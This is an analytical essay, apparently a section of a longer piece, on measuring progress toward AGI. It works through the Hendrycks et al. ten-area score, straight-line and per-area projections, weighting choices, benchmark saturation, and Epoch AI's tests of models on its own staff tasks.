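The researchers Hanson questioned gave percentages without saying what they were counting. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities to count and gives each a fixed number of points. A score of 100% means AGI, which the paper defines as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

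### How the score is built

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together from person to person. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and formed ten areas from the rest, each worth 10 points.

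Each area's points are divided among narrower skills. Mathematics has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Speed has ten one-point tests, including one for drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Long-term memory storage has four points for linking pieces of information, such as a name and a face, and three for remembering the gist of stories and events. The other three are for exact recall, such as repeating a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

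The score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and let graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise a model's score by training it on the questions, but it also means two careful graders can reach different totals.

GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage. It could use information from the current conversation but could not reliably retain it for later ones. GPT-4 also scored zero for long-term memory storage, on-the-spot reasoning, vision and hearing.

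Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not measure physical skill or specialised professional knowledge, and does not directly predict automation or economic effects. They also warn that the total can be misleading and recommend reporting all ten area scores. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still takes its figures for AI from the original 2025 table.

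### A straight line to 100%

GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, a gain of 12.5 points a year. At that pace, the remaining 43 points take:

43 / 12.5 = 3.4 years

AI would reach 100% in early 2029, counting from August 2025. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports GPT-5's score as 58% instead of 57%, which makes the date about two months earlier.

Other curves pass through the same two scores. If the total grows by a constant percentage each year, as compute does, it reaches 100% in mid-2027. If AI closes a constant proportion of the remaining gap to 100% each year, it reaches 95% in 2035 and never reaches 100%. Two scores are not enough to favor one of these curves over another.

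The scores for separate areas show a bigger problem. The last column of this table gives the date when each score would reach 10 points if it kept rising at the rate it did from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | End of 2027 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already reached |
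| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Summer 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Late 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Early 2029 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Early 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Total | 27 | 57 | Early 2029 |

Long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If each area continued at its own pace, the total would be 71% at the end of 2027, compared with 87% on the straight line. It would stop at 77% in late 2032, and reaching 100%, as the straight line does, would require progress in the three areas that had made none.

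Some of the past gains also cannot happen again. Mathematics, together with reading and writing, supplied 10 of the 30 points, and GPT-5 already has full marks in both areas. The other eight areas would have to improve one and a half times as fast as before to keep the total score on the trend line. Another 12 points came from abilities involving images or sound, which GPT-4 lacked under this scoring and which developers can add to a text model only once.

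The "never" dates are no more reliable than the rest, because an area can stay at zero for years and then improve suddenly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might come from a module that keeps adjusting a model's parameters as it gains experience. If a developer got such a module to work, a single release could add much of the missing 10 points.

### Ten equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every area the same weight to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. Changing only the weight of long-term memory storage, where AI does badly, can move the projected date by almost two years. If memory storage had no weight and the other nine areas shared the points equally, GPT-5 would score 63% and the straight line would reach 100% in spring 2028. If memory storage counted for 20%, GPT-5 would score 51% and the date would be early 2030.

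Another score based on the same theory uses very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases half of a system's generality score on sensing and movement and half on the average of its mental abilities. A model with full marks for every mental ability and none for sensing and movement would score 50%. Both scores follow from defensible ideas of intelligence, so we can't tell from psychological theory alone how far AI has come.

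Points also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 received the full two points for calculus, which many well-educated adults cannot do, but none for recalling what someone told it the day before, which nearly everyone can do. In people, these abilities tend to go together closely enough that a good mathematics score is some evidence about a person's other mental abilities. A language model can excel at one and be incapable of the other, so its average is much less informative than a person's.

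### The average and the weakest area

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on rankings based on narrow tests, but objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed would earn nine points towards AGI even if it could not retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar system, which scores 90% overall but has a form of amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. In a plain average, however, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another.

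Suppose a consultant's reports require analysis, writing and memory of what the client has said over several weeks. Each percentage in the table is the share of reports for which a system is good enough at one of these abilities. The system cannot finish a larger share of the reports than its lowest percentage.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 90% | 50% |
| Writing | 90% | 50% |
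| Memory | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 50% |
| Most reports it could finish alone | 0% | 50% |
| Most it could finish if a person supplied the memory | 90% | 50% |

System A has the higher average but cannot finish any reports alone. Perfecting its analysis and writing would raise its average to 67%, but it still could not finish any. Improving its memory to 90% would raise the average by 30 points and let it finish up to 90% of the reports. System A is still the better assistant, because a person can supply what it lacks. An average may therefore be a fair guide to how much a system can help people but a poor guide to whether it can replace them.

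An AI's score in its weakest area is also a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero by that measure, although GPT-5 can do far more. If someone fixed long-term memory storage, the score would jump from 0% to 30%, because speed would then be the weakest area.

A weakness also matters less if developers can work around it. They can make up for missing long-term memory by putting earlier conversations or whole codebases into the text a model reads before answering. Leading models in 2026 can read about a million tokens at once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this workaround is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. But it has had some success, since Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about two working days. A zero for memory therefore rules out less work than the example suggests, though nobody knows how much less.

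### A test that AI nearly completed

AI scores on a single test can rise from very low to nearly perfect without settling whether AI has reached human level. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. The best AI score was about 3% in May 2025. By September 2026, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95% and Fable 5.1 90%.

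Going from 3% to 100% on the test takes five doublings, and AI made almost all of them in 16 months. The test had a known total, like the genome, and Kurzweil's genome argument would have worked well for a forecaster in May 2025. But the test covers very little of the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues place this kind of puzzle under on-the-spot reasoning, where inferring rules is worth four points. GPT-5 already had two of those points, so solving every puzzle would have added at most two to its total.

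Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why a benchmark can saturate long before AI can do human jobs. Designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do, not on human performance, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train models for the test. A rise from 3% to 95% therefore measures progress across a range of difficulty the designers chose, which may be a small part of the distance to human-level AI.

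The percentage also depends on which benchmark a forecaster picks. Journal du Net lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% on OSWorld 2 (a test of computer use), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Read as progress toward general intelligence, these scores would put the same model anywhere from less than halfway to almost three-quarters of the way there.

People still disagree about how close AI is to human level. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. When he asked it to launch a business, it compared 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to create a newsletter for equipment sellers. But he found important areas where it was well behind people, and his definition excludes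 most jobs because using a computer is only part of them.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to measure the remaining gap by testing AI on tasks from his own job. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that models had already matched experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, but had had little effect on the economy.

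Epoch AI expanded the trial that autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to human work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting about 65% of the requirements on average. The models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed on more open-ended parts, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page.

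That 65% does not mean AI could do 65% of the jobs. Suppose a task has five requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all five only 12% of the time:

0.65⁵ = 0.12

Raising the chance of meeting each requirement from 40% to 65% increases the share of fully completed tasks from 1% to 12%. Raising it another 25 points, to 90%, increases the share to 59%. Equal gains in the average score therefore produce very different gains in completed tasks. A model that fails the same open-ended requirement every time can average 80% and never complete a task.

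None of the six models in Epoch AI's November trial met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on its Capabilities Index. This is strong evidence that a leading benchmark score does not make a model a satisfactory replacement for Epoch AI's staff. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because the tasks come from one small research organisation.

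OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day Epoch AI published these results. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a professional-work benchmark that gives partial credit. The main score on a legal benchmark in the same announcement is stricter, giving zero to any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. This is closer to how a client would judge the work, and it means a single weakness can lower the score much more.

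The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, also counts only finished work in its Remote Labor Index. Human evaluators compare AI's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's and count the projects where AI did at least as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That gain is about 14% of the way from 2.5% to 100% in percentage points, but half of the way in doublings, with 2.7 done and 2.7 left. Neither calculation gives a reliable date if the remaining projects are harder than those AI has already succeeded on, which they may be.

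### What the scores are good for

A percentage of general intelligence is still more useful than an undefined claim that AGI is near. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. A narrow product could meet that test, whereas the AGI score measures specific abilities that outsiders can check. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the critic of METR's 50% horizon, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, so people who disagree about AI's progress can still agree on what to test.

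Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who use the same definition of AGI and the same data still reach very different conclusions about when it will arrive. Agreeing on a definition would therefore not settle the date, but it would at least let people say which result would change their minds.

The separate area scores are the most useful to a forecaster because they show which abilities AI still lacks. Later evidence supports the low score for long-term memory storage. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that models struggled to do so. Hallucinations, which lowered GPT-5's score for memory retrieval by four points, may now be a smaller problem. Mollick writes that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations,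 though this is one user's impression and not a graded result. A first clear gain in memory storage would be more informative to a forecaster than an equal gain in general knowledge, because it would show that developers had begun to solve a problem on which GPT-5 had made no measurable progress.
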